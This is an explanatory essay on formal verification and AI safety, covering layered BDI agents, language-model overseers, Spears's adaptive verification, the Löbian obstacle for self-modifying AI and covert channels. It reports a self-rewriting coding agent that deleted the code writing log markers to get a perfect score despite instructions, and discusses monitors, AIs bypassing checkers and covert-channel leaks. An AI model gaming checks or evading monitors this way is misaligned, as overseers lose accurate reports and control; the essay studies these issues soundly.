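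Veres thought engineers could at most aim for an agent that never intentionally does the wrong thing and, if its hardware fails, takes the action most likely to turn out well. But sometimes the requirements conflict, as they may when a rescue robot has to choose between two injured people. He said the robot then has to behave as a moral agent, which applies principles to a broad understanding of the situation, and that such agents will probably need the knowledge of an educated adult.

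Veres's requirement is hard to reconcile with Michael Fisher's advice to keep the agent small, because nobody can write down what an educated adult knows in 1,000 rules. If the knowledge goes into the lower layers instead, the verified agent depends on them for its beliefs about which action is right. Veres may well be correct about what a moral agent needs, but a robot that meets his requirement would be very difficult to verify with the group's method.

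### When a language model decides

In the agents that companies now build from language models, the learned component usually makes the decisions and ordinary programs carry them out, which is almost the reverse of the layered design. Researchers have tried to preserve some of the older ideas by having the model express its beliefs, desires and intentions in words.

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes one such system, NatBDI, which stores beliefs as sentences and uses a language-inference model to determine whether they satisfy a plan's conditions. People can read the beliefs, but a model checker can no longer check every combination. The cruise control has 16 combinations, whereas there are about 10⁴⁰ ways to string together ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Even if a checker could check them all, whether a plan applies would still depend on a learned model.

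Written reasons are also weaker evidence of why a system acted than an agent's beliefs. The cruise control accelerates because the belief "safe" triggers a rule. When a language model writes "I believe the gap is safe", nothing in its design guarantees that the sentence reflects what led to the action. *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) argues that language model agents are random, sensitive to wording and without a lasting state of their own, even when designers add an external memory. That undermines the assumption that they have a stable set of beliefs to verify.

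*MemeEconomy* (2026) tested whether other language models, acting as overseers, could catch an agent's harmful choices by reading its stated beliefs, desires and intentions. The agents chose memes for a simulated forum, and the overseers also saw the picture and the forum's rules. GPT-5.1 caught a third of the harmful choices, while Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash each caught half. Between a third and 57% of the choices they blocked were not harmful. This is weak evidence about what overseers can do, because the figures for GPT-5.1 would fit a test of only 19 choices, six of them harmful, and stronger models have appeared since. But it does show that readable reasons don't ensure that an overseer will spot a bad decision.

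Michael Fisher, now at the University of Manchester, remains sceptical of relying on learned systems for everything. In *Insulating Robotics from an AI Winter* (2025), he blames the "AI can solve everything" mantra for what he calls an AI bubble. His university page lists recent work including a faster form of BDI agent, a way to verify modular robots part by part, and a 2024 industry standard for autonomous systems that fail safely. Dennis has published a book on the method, with tutorials for programming and verifying BDI agents.

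*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop that he and Dennis attended, calls the choice between symbolic and learned AI a compromise. Symbolic systems, such as rational agents, are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones usually scale better. The report's 11 case studies include a fire-fighting drone and an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes. Machine learning is not central to eight of them, two use it for perception, and the nuclear industry's requirements constrain it in the last. So the layered design is still practical for specialised robots, but these cases don't test it on a system whose main decisions come from a learned model.

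The success of language models also doesn't settle Michael Fisher's prediction, because Muehlhauser had asked whether a logical agent *could* keep the top role. *From Language to Action* (2025), a review of language-model agents, recommends combining them with BDI agents to make their decisions verifiable.

One way to do that is to use the rational agent as the kind of governor Michael Fisher described to MIRI. The agent would permit or block each action the language model proposes. Engineers could prove, for example, that the agent never approves a payment above £1,000 unless it believes a manager has signed for it. Ordinary software can read the amount and check a digital signature, so the agent's beliefs about both would be fairly reliable. A rule against misleading messages would have the same weakness as Kathleen Fisher's monitor, because the agent would probably depend on an unverified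 learned model to recognise them.

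## Diana Spears and MIRI on systems that learn or rewrite themselves

If training changes a rational agent's plans, someone has to run the model checker again, and one run could take more than an hour for the satellites that Michael Fisher's group verified. Diana Spears, formerly of the US Naval Research Laboratory, had tried to make this second check fast enough for an agent to do while it works. Muehlhauser asked her about it in 2013 or 2014, when MIRI was working on the harder problem of how an AI could approve a change to the part of itself that approves changes.

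### Verifying a plan that changes

*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon 2011) sets out Spears's method. Gordon was her earlier name, and 2011 is the date of an online copy of the article, which had won an award from her laboratory in 2001. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's First Law, under which a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm. Nobody can check a rule that general, so engineers have to replace it with specific properties, such as "never delete a user's file". An Asimovian agent is one that can work out reasonably quickly whether such properties still hold after it has adapted.

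The agent's plan is a finite automaton, which lists the agent's states, the actions it may take in each, and the state that each action leads to. Before the agent goes into service, a model checker verifies that the plan has the required properties. The agent then makes small changes to the plan when circumstances require them, such as adding or deleting a transition between states. The agent can skip re-verification if a theorem shows that this kind of change cannot break the kind of property in question. Otherwise, a program rechecks only what the change could have affected. If the property no longer holds, the agent tries a different change or repairs the plan.

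Spears's example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. One rover collects samples, the other carries them to the lander, and the lander sends data to Earth. The safety property is that the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting. The liveness property is that whenever the first rover hands something over, the lander eventually receives a delivery. The three automata representing the rovers and lander have only seven states in total, but she thought most readers could not tell by looking at them whether the properties hold.

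### A robot with three states

A simpler example is a hospital robot with this plan:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | Charge | Depot |
| Depot | Load medicine | Corridor |
| Corridor | Drive | Ward |
| Ward | Unload | Depot |

The safety property is that the robot never takes the staff lift. The liveness property is that whenever it loads medicine, it eventually unloads. Both hold at first, but some changes break them.

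| Change to the plan | Never takes the lift | Eventually unloads |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "charge" | Holds | Holds |
| Redirect "drive" so that it leads back to the corridor | Holds | Fails |
| Add "take the staff lift" from corridor to ward | Fails | Holds |
| Add "wait" in the corridor | Holds | Fails |
| Add "wait" in the depot | Holds | Holds |

Adding a transition can therefore break either kind of property, so the agent has to check. Gordon proves that deleting a transition cannot break any property, because every remaining sequence of actions was already possible and covered by the original verification. The same reasoning applies when the agent narrows the conditions under which it makes a transition.

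This holds even for liveness because the theorem considers only sequences of actions that go on for ever. If the robot deletes "drive", it can load medicine and get stuck in the corridor, but the only endless sequence left is to charge for ever, in which the robot never loads anything. The liveness property therefore holds, although the patients may not get their medicine. Spears rules out such dead ends by assuming that the learning program always leaves the agent with a next state. An obvious way to satisfy that assumption is to have the robot stay where it is, as in the second row, and this does break the liveness property. Deleting a transition can therefore stop an agent from finishing its task, but formally the property fails because of the transition that replaces the deleted one.

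Redirecting a transition preserves safety if the new destination is a state the agent could already reach from its starting point, since no new action becomes possible. If the agent could not reach that state before, a forbidden action may be available there.

With several agents, even this guarantee no longer holds for redirecting a transition. Suppose the lander changes its plan so that it keeps transmitting at a moment when it used to start receiving. The lander does nothing it could not do before, but the second rover may now deliver while the lander transmits, which breaks the safety property. Only deleting or narrowing transitions remains safe without a check.

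### How much time the shorter check saves

In the main experiments, Spears used three agents with up to 45 states each. With 45 states each, their combined plan had 45³ = 91,125 states and 12 possible joint actions in each state. The table gives average times over 30 runs for agents of this size.

| Change | Property | Full check | Fastest shorter check | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one transition | Safety | 0.40 s | under 0.002 s | over 200 times |
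| Any one transition | Liveness | 0.77 s | 0.09 s | 8 times |
| A new action alongside an existing one | Safety | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s | about 100,000 times |
| A new action alongside an existing one | Liveness | 48 min | 0.000006 s | about 480 million times |

Spears told MIRI that the last result was a half-billion-fold speed-up, and added that her plans were tiny by real-world standards. When the hospital robot learns a second way to get from one state to another, the program checks the new action against the existing one. If the existing action is "drive", the new one can be anything except loading medicine. If the existing action is "unload", the new one must also unload. The program never looks at the rest of the plan, so the check takes no longer for a large plan than for a small one.

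The drawback is that it rejects many harmless changes. For example, it would reject a change that let the robot leave the ward without unloading, even if the robot always unloaded at a later stop. In the test with 45 states, half of its answers were false alarms. It never approves a change that breaks the property, so an agent could respond to a rejection by trying other changes, and it could try many because each attempt would take six millionths of a second.

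But the half-billion figure exaggerates the benefit, because the full check searched for every violation, found 12,553 on average, and had to start a further search for each. An agent that only needed a yes or no could have stopped at the first violation. In the second row, where none of the changes broke the property, the shorter check was only eight times faster. That smaller speedup is probably a better guide to what an agent gains on liveness properties when the effects of a change can spread through the plan. The seL4 team had a similar problem when a small change to the kernel required long repairs to the proof.

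### What carries over to other learners

Spears doubted that her original approach would scale. She told MIRI that she had always found formal methods hard to extend to complex real-world problems because they need too much computation. Over her career she had come to prefer checking a system while it runs. Researchers at NASA's Ames centre had followed up her work by comparing an adaptive system's behaviour with a reference model during operation, and by replacing her logical properties with ones from control theory, such as stability. A group at SRI began with model checking but later moved towards run-time monitors too.

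Her article also lists limits unrelated to scale. The method cannot handle plans that involve chance, or deadlines such as "unload within ten minutes". She left open how to deal with several changes at once.

These limits matter for neural networks because a single training step usually changes nearly all of the weights slightly, which leaves no small changed part to recheck, and because no weight change corresponds to deleting a transition. Anyone verifying the network has to start over after each round of training.

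The theorem about deletion carries over much better. If a neural network chooses only among moves that Platzer's proof has shown to be safe, it only removes options from a verified set, so retraining it cannot break the safety property. The network could still break a liveness property if it always chose to stand still and the model allowed that.

Spears thought self-repair was the most important topic to research next. Her group controlled swarms of robots with artificial forces, so that a formation returned to shape after a disturbance without anyone planning the repair. She recommended a controller of this kind with a separate monitor above it wherever people need strict guarantees. For commercial products, she wanted monitors and shut-off mechanisms independent of the system's own control and not connected to the internet. She considered this urgent because she thought autonomy was already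 outpacing safety outside the transport industry.

### An AI that has to approve its successor

Spears's agents change their plans, but the model checker stays the same. MIRI was interested in an AI that might rewrite its entire program, including the part that decides which changes to accept, or build a new AI to replace itself.

MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013) explains the problem with a toy model. Fallenstein, a researcher at Bristol University who had attended two of MIRI's workshops, imagines an AI that takes an action only if it can prove that the outcome will be good. Such an AI would not give itself bad goals, because it could not prove that doing so leads to a good outcome. But it cannot accept even a successor that follows the same rule and has the same goals, for a reason that comes from mathematical logic.

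Fallenstein expected a real AI to prove only how its program would behave on an ideal computer. It would use probability for everything else, including hardware faults and whether its actions have good results in the world. She wanted proof of the program's behavior because the AI might rewrite itself billions of times. For a 99% chance that nothing goes wrong over a billion rewrites, the risk each time must be no more than about one in 100 billion.

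Steinhardt had suggested using a martingale, a kind of random process, instead. He pointed out that failures can be made to correlate, so that their risks don't simply add up. In the extreme case, a single flaw would cause every failure, and a 1% risk at each step would mean a 1% risk overall, however many steps there were. Fallenstein accepted that this allows somewhat larger risks, but replied that the AI still needs to be extremely confident about most rewrites. She said experiments can't provide this confidence because nobody can test what a far more powerful AI would do.

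Her reply is convincing about experiments but not about proof. A mistake in the definition of "good" would cause every rewrite to fail in the same way, and more rigorous proofs would not make that failure less likely.

### Where Löb's theorem comes in

Let T be the formal theory in which the AI writes its proofs. T has to include basic arithmetic, which is enough to let it express statements about proofs, since one can encode a proof as a number. Write Prov(S) for the statement "T proves S". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that

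if T proves "Prov(S) → S", then T proves S.

In other words, T can prove "if I can prove S, then S is true" only when it can prove S anyway.

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's more famous theorem that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "Prov(S) → S", and let U be T plus the assumption that S is false. Then U proves that T does not prove S. If T doesn't prove S, adding "S is false" to T creates no contradiction, so U proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, U must then be inconsistent. The assumption that S is false therefore contradicts T, so T proves S.

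If a theory could prove in general that whatever it proves is true, it could prove "Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1. So a consistent theory cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable.

The AI runs into this as soon as it considers a successor:

1. Its rule requires a proof that whatever the successor does will be good.
2. By reading the successor's program, it can prove that the successor takes an action only if T proves that action good.
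3. To finish the argument, it needs "if T proves this action good, then it is good" for every action the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves good.

The AI would therefore have to find a separate proof for each action its successor might take. But it would build a more capable successor because it can't work out all the good actions itself, just as people write chess programs because they can't work out all the good moves. So it has to judge the successor by how the successor reasons, and its own theory doesn't allow the last step of that judgment.

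Limited memory and computing time do not remove the difficulty, because a version of Löb's theorem also applies to programs with bounded resources.

### Partial remedies

One remedy is to give the AI a stronger theory than its successor. If T₀ is the base theory, T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An AI that uses T₁₀₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₉₈. After a thousand generations, the last AI uses T₀ and cannot approve any successor in this way. Each generation also has a weaker theory than the one before, although the purpose was to build better AIs. Starting at an infinite level would only postpone the problem, because the levels would still run out after finitely many steps.

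Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, looked for agents that approve very similar agents with similar goals, repeating the pattern like tiles on a floor. They found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the puzzle only partly solved. In one method, every AI in the chain uses the same theory, which contains a counter that goes down by one with each successor. Nobody specifies the counter's starting value, so no AI in the chain has to state how many generations remain.

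An AI that trusted its successors too easily would have a different problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an AI has to press a button at some point, but may leave it until tomorrow if it can prove that tomorrow's version will make sure it gets pressed. Tomorrow's version follows the same rule and can leave it until the day after. Each version seems to have a good reason to wait, so none of them ever presses the button. The AI does nothing forbidden but never finishes its task, like the hospital robot that waits in the corridor.

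### Whether any real system meets the obstacle

Fallenstein later debated the subject online with a critic who had worked on both AI and program verification. The critic found the case for studying Löb's theorem very abstract, saying that MIRI had given no concrete example of a system that faced the obstacle and that every example the critic could think of suggested the opposite. The critic also found it implausible that the obstacle applied to human reasoning. The critic thought an AI could require a proof of safety with each proposed modification. This would rule out changes that are safe but not provably safe, which did not seem to the critic a great loss.

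Fallenstein answered that MIRI had started from the idea of requiring a proof for each change, and that this leads directly to the obstacle. She could describe toy models that get stuck, but not a real self-rewriting AI that does, because nobody could yet describe any general AI that works in the real world. She also thought existing verification was a poor guide, because engineers typically prove facts about what a particular program does, such as that a loop ends because a variable gets smaller each time. An AI that builds an AI that builds another has to prove that its successor will reason correctly about a program nobody has written yet. She agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into the obstacle, but doubted that it could provide enough confidence for billions of rewrites.

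Her explanation for the missing example is fair, but it means the obstacle's practical importance depends on a prediction about how people will build AI. The obstacle matters if an AI approves its successors by formal proof, but it does not arise in this form if people or AIs judge successors by testing them, as developers do with neural networks.

In one small example from verification, John Harrison used the theorem prover HOL Light in 2006 to check the prover's own logical core. To prove the full core consistent, he had to add an axiom that the core lacks. The extra axiom matters little to people who check a prover once, and becomes a problem only in a long chain of systems that each have to approve the next.

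MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013) describes the closest thing to the example the critic wanted, an attempt in Switzerland to build a Gödel machine, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Steunebrink was a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group. One part of the machine, the Solver, does useful tasks. Another, the Searcher, looks for improvements to any of the machine's code, including its own. At the start, the Searcher may change code only if it has a proof that the change is beneficial in the long run, as measured by a utility function that people supply.

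Suppose the Searcher finds a faster version of itself that accepts the same changes. It may be easy to prove that the two versions accept the same changes, but finding those changes sooner helps only if they are improvements. The Searcher's only information about them is that each will come with a proof. To conclude that they are improvements, it would have to prove that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out, so unless the Searcher finds another argument, it can't make even this harmless change.

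Steunebrink listed Löb's theorem as a possible theoretical hurdle, but most of what he told MIRI was about engineering. He thought the technical problem of letting a program inspect itself at any time had been solved. His system, Sleight, divides a program's operation into tiny blocks and can interrupt it between any two blocks, which gives about 50 million opportunities to interrupt each second on an ordinary desktop computer. A process in Sleight can ruin itself, but it can't crash the program that runs it.

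The proofs were further off. Steunebrink was still encoding the rules by which the system runs so that a program inside it could reason about them. Theorem provers also usually assume that what they reason about doesn't change, but a Gödel machine's prover has to reason about a system that includes itself while it is running. An AI can avoid this problem by studying a static copy of itself, or by building a successor instead of changing its own code. But Steunebrink warned that it may be impossible, or unethical, to stop a powerful successor that turns out to be flawed.

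Steunebrink was not optimistic that someone could program an ultimate algorithm, start it and wait. He thought people might have to bring up an AI as parents bring up a child, with a lot of interaction and occasional tests and corrections, which he called the "raising of the machines". He was also working on a second architecture, meant to grow from a small initial program, because he did not want to rely on proofs alone. So the person closest to building what MIRI was theorising about expected to need the kind of testing that Yudkowsky distrusted, though he did not claim that testing would be enough.

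### Whether the checker changes too

| | Spears's agents | A proof-based AI that replaces itself |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Transitions in a plan | Any part of the program |
| Who checks the change | A separate model checker | The AI, and later its successors |
| What the check must establish | A stated property of a finite plan | That all later actions and rewrites will be good |
| Whether the checker can change | No | Yes |

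Löb's theorem doesn't affect Spears's agents because the model checker doesn't have to prove its own soundness. People decided to trust it before the agents were deployed, for reasons such as its small size, its track record or a proof in a stronger theory. Their trust can be mistaken, but it doesn't depend on the agent's own reasoning.

This suggests a compromise in which an AI may rewrite everything except a small, fixed proof checker, like those that already check programs written by language models. The AI could then improve its own code any number of times, and later changes would be as reliable as the first.

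The compromise works well for changes with a clear specification, such as a faster sorting routine that must give the same results as the old one. It is less useful for a new decision-making component, because someone has to state what all its decisions must have in common. The AI must also be unable to bypass the checker. If it could build a separate machine that never submits anything to the checker, the designers would have to prohibit this or prove that the new machine is safe, which is MIRI's original problem.

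Fallenstein expected more than this, and told MIRI that a future AI would prove theorems about all of its own parts. This surprised Muehlhauser, who knew how badly formal verification scales. For parts like image recognition, she had in mind modest theorems, such as that the program always finishes within a certain number of steps. This is easy to prove for most image-recognition networks, which perform a fixed number of operations on each image. But she wanted much stronger proofs about the code that checks whether a rewrite preserves the AI's goals. If those goals are spread through the weights of a large neural network, nobody knows how to state the theorem to be proved.

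### Later work

In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented one of the remedies in the theorem prover HOL4. It uses the principle "if S is provable, then S", which, by Löb's theorem, a theory cannot have about itself. Their version needs an extra, very strong axiom of set theory, so the trusting theory is again stronger than the trusted one. With an infinite series of such axioms, they could extend the method to systems that replace themselves. Their work showed that the idea works in real proof software, but it did not produce a self-improving AI.

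Other researchers considered agents that reason with probabilities instead of certainty. Stuart Armstrong had noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to such agents, though he didn't show that they would approve their successors. Fallenstein was more cautious, because similar paradoxes affect simple ways of assigning probabilities to statements about oneself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results of the kind Armstrong left out. It examines conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. This is closer to how an AI would have to deal with an uncertain world, but the theory still describes idealised agents.

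Steunebrink later worked on a project called Experience-based AI. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* that the project had a recommended grant of $196,650 and started from the worry that highly intelligent machines might use self-modification to break important constraints.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, is the best-known recent descendant of the Gödel machine, but it does not rely on proof. It is a coding agent, built on a language model, that rewrites its own code. It tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps a growing collection of versions to build on. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, its score rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the agent's tools and working methods.

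In one experiment, the researchers wanted the agent to stop faking tool use, which they detected with special markers in its logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them.

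## Emil Vassev, Johann Schumann and Jonathan Millen on what a correct proof leaves out

A system can be proved to satisfy its specification exactly and still do the harm people meant to prevent, much as the coding agent that deleted its log markers got a perfect score without doing what the researchers wanted. Jonathan Millen learned this about proofs early in his career as a security researcher at MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government. Muehlhauser interviewed Millen, Emil Vassev, and Johann Schumann of NASA's Ames centre about how much a proof is worth.

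### A leak the proof allowed

In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls a meeting about an experimental security kernel for the PDP-11/45, a 1970s minicomputer. He had just proved that the kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, a standard set of rules for protecting classified data. Lee Schiller, the kernel's designer, then explained how a program with access to secrets could signal to a program without clearance by using up the disk quota. Millen found this "profoundly disturbing".

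The model has two main rules. A program may not read data with a higher classification than its own, and it may not write to data with a lower one, since it could otherwise copy secrets to a lower level. The rules apply to files and similar objects, but not to the amount of free space on the disk.

Suppose the two programs share a quota of 1,000 blocks. The program with the secrets fills the quota to send a 1 and leaves some blocks free to send a 0. The other program then tries to create a small file, records a 1 if the kernel refuses and a 0 if it doesn't, and deletes any file it created. Neither program has broken either rule, so the proof is correct. At ten signals a second, the first program can leak a 512-bit encryption key in about 51 seconds.

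This is a covert channel, a way for programs that are forbidden to communicate to do so through a resource they share. Other covert channels use timing. For example, a program can keep the processor busy to send a 1 or leave it idle to send a 0, and the receiver measures how long its own work takes.

Researchers responded with a stronger requirement called noninterference, under which nothing the other program does may change what the program without clearance can observe. The quota fails this test because the kernel's response depends on the secret program. The seL4 team's confidentiality proof establishes a form of noninterference, although it leaves out timing. But Millen told MIRI that strict versions count even a fraction of a bit as a leak, while the practical concern is whether somebody can set up a channel that keeps running. Some early analysis tools also reported channels that did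 not exist.

Designers can reduce leaks that they cannot eliminate. Millen describes systems that add small random errors to the clock, and one that adds a fixed delay to every kernel request, which slows the leak along with everything else. A US government guideline treated 100 bits a second as a high rate because many terminals ran at that speed. By 1999 researchers knew of hardware channels that carried thousands of bits a second.

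He also told MIRI that weaknesses can come from anywhere in the system beneath a secure interface, including the hardware. Spectre, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2018, is a good example. It affected most of the processors then in use, even though processor makers routinely use model checking, which Millen had cited as evidence for formal methods. These processors run a program's predicted next steps early and discard the work if the prediction is wrong. Their results are correct, but the discarded work leaves traces that another program can detect by timing its access to memory.

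Muehlhauser did not ask Millen how this applies to AI. Millen's main advice was not to let an enemy program the computer that holds your data, and he called preventing this the hard part. To use a covert channel, an attacker normally has to plant a program that finds and encodes the secrets. A capable AI agent is already running on the computer and has the data it works with. If nobody knows whether the agent will try to leak that data, a proof that it has no permission to send messages is not enough to rule out a leak.

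*Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, the MIRI essay, cites covert channels as a problem that researchers studied successfully decades before anyone saw an attack. Millen was more guarded, saying that people may never know when the first attacks happened, because the stolen data stays where it was and victims prefer not to admit the theft. His only evidence of attacks before 1999 was that Robert Morris, a former chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, had confirmed at a workshop that there had been some. In Millen's experience, people usually notice weaknesses that already exist. Even early warning doesn't guarantee a repair. One weakness in internet connections became known in 1985, a hacker exploited it in 1995, and a widespread solution was only becoming feasible when Millen spoke to MIRI.

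### Provable security

Cryptographers had the same experience with codes they called "provably secure". Muehlhauser used this history in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, published on 3 October 2013.

His main example is a code that Michael Rabin introduced in 1979. The sender squares the message, divides by a public number that is the product of two secret primes, and sends only the remainder. Rabin proved that anyone who can decrypt such messages can also find the two primes. The code seemed secure because nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers, but the proof of its security assumes that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved.

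A more serious problem is that an attacker may be able to get the owner to do the decrypting. For example, if n is 77, the attacker can pick 10, square it to get 100, and send 23, the remainder after dividing by 77. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the owner's machine returns 32, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77, and the code is broken. Rabin's proof is correct, and the attack relies on it, because the proof shows how to use the ability to decrypt to find the factors. But the proof doesn't account for an attacker who can get the owner to decrypt chosen numbers.

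Muehlhauser also mentions a digital signature scheme that its designers published in 2007 with a four-page security proof. Two years later, other researchers broke the scheme and found a mistake in the proof. A proof checker would probably have caught that mistake, but not the problem with Rabin's code.

Another case followed in 2017, when Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens attacked WPA2, the standard that protected most wireless networks. Researchers had proved that its opening exchange keeps the encryption key secret. The attack gets a device to install the same key twice, which resets a counter and makes some of the traffic readable without revealing the key.

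Muehlhauser concluded from the earlier cases that no system can be provably secure in the strongest sense, because nobody can be completely certain that the requirements are right or that the proof is free of error. He said the same of a "provably friendly" AI, and expected its specification to be harder to write than one for security because it would involve so much philosophy. He still thought proofs were worth having because they give people more confidence than they could otherwise have.

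He summed up MIRI's message as "If we prove it correct, it might work", and added that without a proof it definitely won't. His examples support the first claim by showing that proved systems can fail, but they don't show that unproved ones must.

### A large generator and a small checker

Schumann helped design a method for certifying aerospace software generated by an unreliable program. In MIRI's *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems* (2014), he explains which parts of the method people have to trust.

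A generator turns a high-level description into code and adds notes on what should be true at each point. Another program turns the code and notes into a list of logical claims that are provable only if the code is safe. A theorem prover looks for the proofs, and a small checker checks each one. The generator and the prover each had tens of thousands of lines, too many to verify at the time, but neither has to be correct. If the prover makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof.

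Suppose the generated code reads from a table with entries 0 to 9. If the generator wrongly notes that the position never exceeds 12, the proof fails and nobody uses the code. But if the people who wrote the safety rules mistakenly put the last entry at 10, the code can read past the end of the table even though every proof succeeds. Schumann said the practical bottleneck of the system was these rules and the assumed facts about the subject.

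He compared the design to factorisation. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check an answer by multiplying. However, multiplying shows only that the factors give the right product, not that they are prime. A program that factors 1,001 into 7 × 143 passes the check, although 143 is 11 × 13, and so does one that answers 1 × 1,001. Computers can also test quickly whether a number is prime, so a designer who notices the gap can close it.

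Schumann's method is attractive for AI because nobody has to understand the system that produces the answer. Its scope depends on which outputs can be checked completely and with little effort.

| Output | Cheap check | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Prime factors | Multiply them | Factors that are not prime |
| A delivery route under 500 km | Add up the distances | A route along a closed road |
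| The shortest possible route | None known that always works | |
| A formal proof | Check each step | A proof of the wrong theorem |
| A program | Run some tests | Errors on other inputs |
| A new drug | None for long-term side effects | |

A requirement can be checked easily and completely if it concerns only the output and somebody can write it down. That usually isn't possible if it concerns what happens after people use the output. For example, a computer can easily add up the weights of a molecule's atoms, but checking whether the molecule harms patients is harder because the answer depends on the patients as well.

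### How many errors a specification contains

In Schumann's experience, a formula longer than five lines very probably contains a bug. He told MIRI that he expected at least as many bugs in the specification of any reasonably complex program as in its code.

The seL4 project offers some support. According to the team's 2009 paper, linking the two specifications led to about 300 changes in the abstract one and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes, roughly 250, concerned bugs in the algorithms or the design, compared with the 160 defects that testing and proof uncovered in the C code. The team found these bugs because the two specifications had to match each other and the code. A mistake in all three, or a requirement nobody thought of, would not cause a mismatch.

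In an interview for MIRI, Muehlhauser asked Vassev how much safety formal verification adds, giving the example of a space probe whose chance of success might rise from 70% with testing alone to 90% with verification. Vassev's intuition was that formal methods may help to build a system with "up to 99% safety guarantee" by finding flaws early and improving both the requirements and the tests. He gave no figure for the same system without formal methods, so his answer doesn't show how much they add. A 1% risk would be excellent for a mission to Mars, but with about 100,000 airline flights a day, it would mean a thousand accidents a day.

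Schumann also expected a substantial gain, but he knew of no empirical test and thought an unbiased one would be very hard to run. Millen thought demanding experiments was unfair, because people build so few security kernels that the results could never be statistically significant. That is true of kernels, but other verified programs are easier to compare.

A 2011 study of compilers by Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah is the closest thing to an experiment. They fed randomly generated C programs to 11 compilers and reported more than 325 bugs to the developers. By the end, CompCert, the verified compiler, was the only one they could not get to produce wrong code, after about six years of processor time. The mistakes they had found in earlier versions were outside the verified part. CompCert is smaller and does less than the other compilers, which may explain some of the difference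 but probably not all.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified systems that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None were in the verified code. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects each system to the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

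Both studies suggest that proof removes almost all errors of the kind it covers, and that the remaining errors are at the boundary, where Schumann and Millen expected trouble. Neither study gives a percentage for how much safer proof makes a whole system, because that depends on how many of the system's dangers the specification covers, which is nearly all of them for a compiler but far fewer for a car driving among pedestrians.

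### The car and the pedestrians

Muehlhauser asked Vassev what engineers could prove about a self-driving car, given that nobody can formalise "never injure a pedestrian". Vassev suggested listing the critical situations and specifying what the car must do in each. For example, it should slow to 20 mph near children or a school, and turn off its engine if the brakes fail near pedestrians.

Engineers can prove that a car always obeys the first rule, provided it can recognise children and schools. But a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 10 metres to stop from 20 mph. If a child steps out 5 metres ahead, the car hits the child at about 19 mph while still obeying the rule.

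The second rule may do harm, because turning off the engine does not stop a moving car and in many cars makes the steering heavier just when the car has to swerve. Vassev gave the rules only as illustrations and would no doubt have revised them for a real car, but both are much shorter than five lines.

Vassev thought engineers could formalise anything they can measure, quantify or describe as a function. He doubted they could formalise goals that a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree, such as "the passenger has a pleasant journey", and he said formal methods of the time could not express ethics, feelings or cultural differences. He also counted liveness properties, such as "the passenger eventually arrives", among the difficult cases. This was too pessimistic, since that example is easy to write in logic and Michael Fisher's group had proved liveness properties of its satellites.

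Vassev distinguished deductive guarantees, which hold without exception under their assumptions, from probabilistic ones, which hold with a stated probability. He thought deductive guarantees were possible only for simple properties, because an automatic search for a proof may never end. However, people had already guided a theorem prover through the proof of the seL4 microkernel. Probabilistic guarantees give less confidence but can cover more complex properties, and he recommended using both kinds.

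A deductive proof could establish that the car stops in time if a pedestrian is at least 11 metres away, the sensors detect the pedestrian and the brakes work. If the sensors miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and the brakes fail once in 10,000 times, the chance that the car doesn't stop in time is at most 0.001 + 0.0001, or 11 in 10,000. This limit holds even if the two failures tend to happen together. But the failure rates have to come from tests, so the guarantee depends on how accurate those tests are.

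Schumann was most concerned about people as part of the system. He considered accurately predicting how people behave when they share control with a machine a big unsolved problem. In the Überlingen collision, the system that failed included the warning device, the airline's instructions to its pilots and an understaffed control centre. When an engine exploded on a Qantas A380, the pilots received about 400 messages. Some contradicted each other, and others would have been dangerous to follow, though each might have been correct according to its own specification. Schumann said that a fully automatic aircraft might have handled Überlingen safely, but that automatic and human-controlled vehicles would have to share the sky and the roads.

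### From "best technique" to "only path"

*We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), published on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems, called proof the best current technique for guaranteeing safety. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro, makes the stronger claim that proof is the only path to an advanced AI that people can be sure of controlling.

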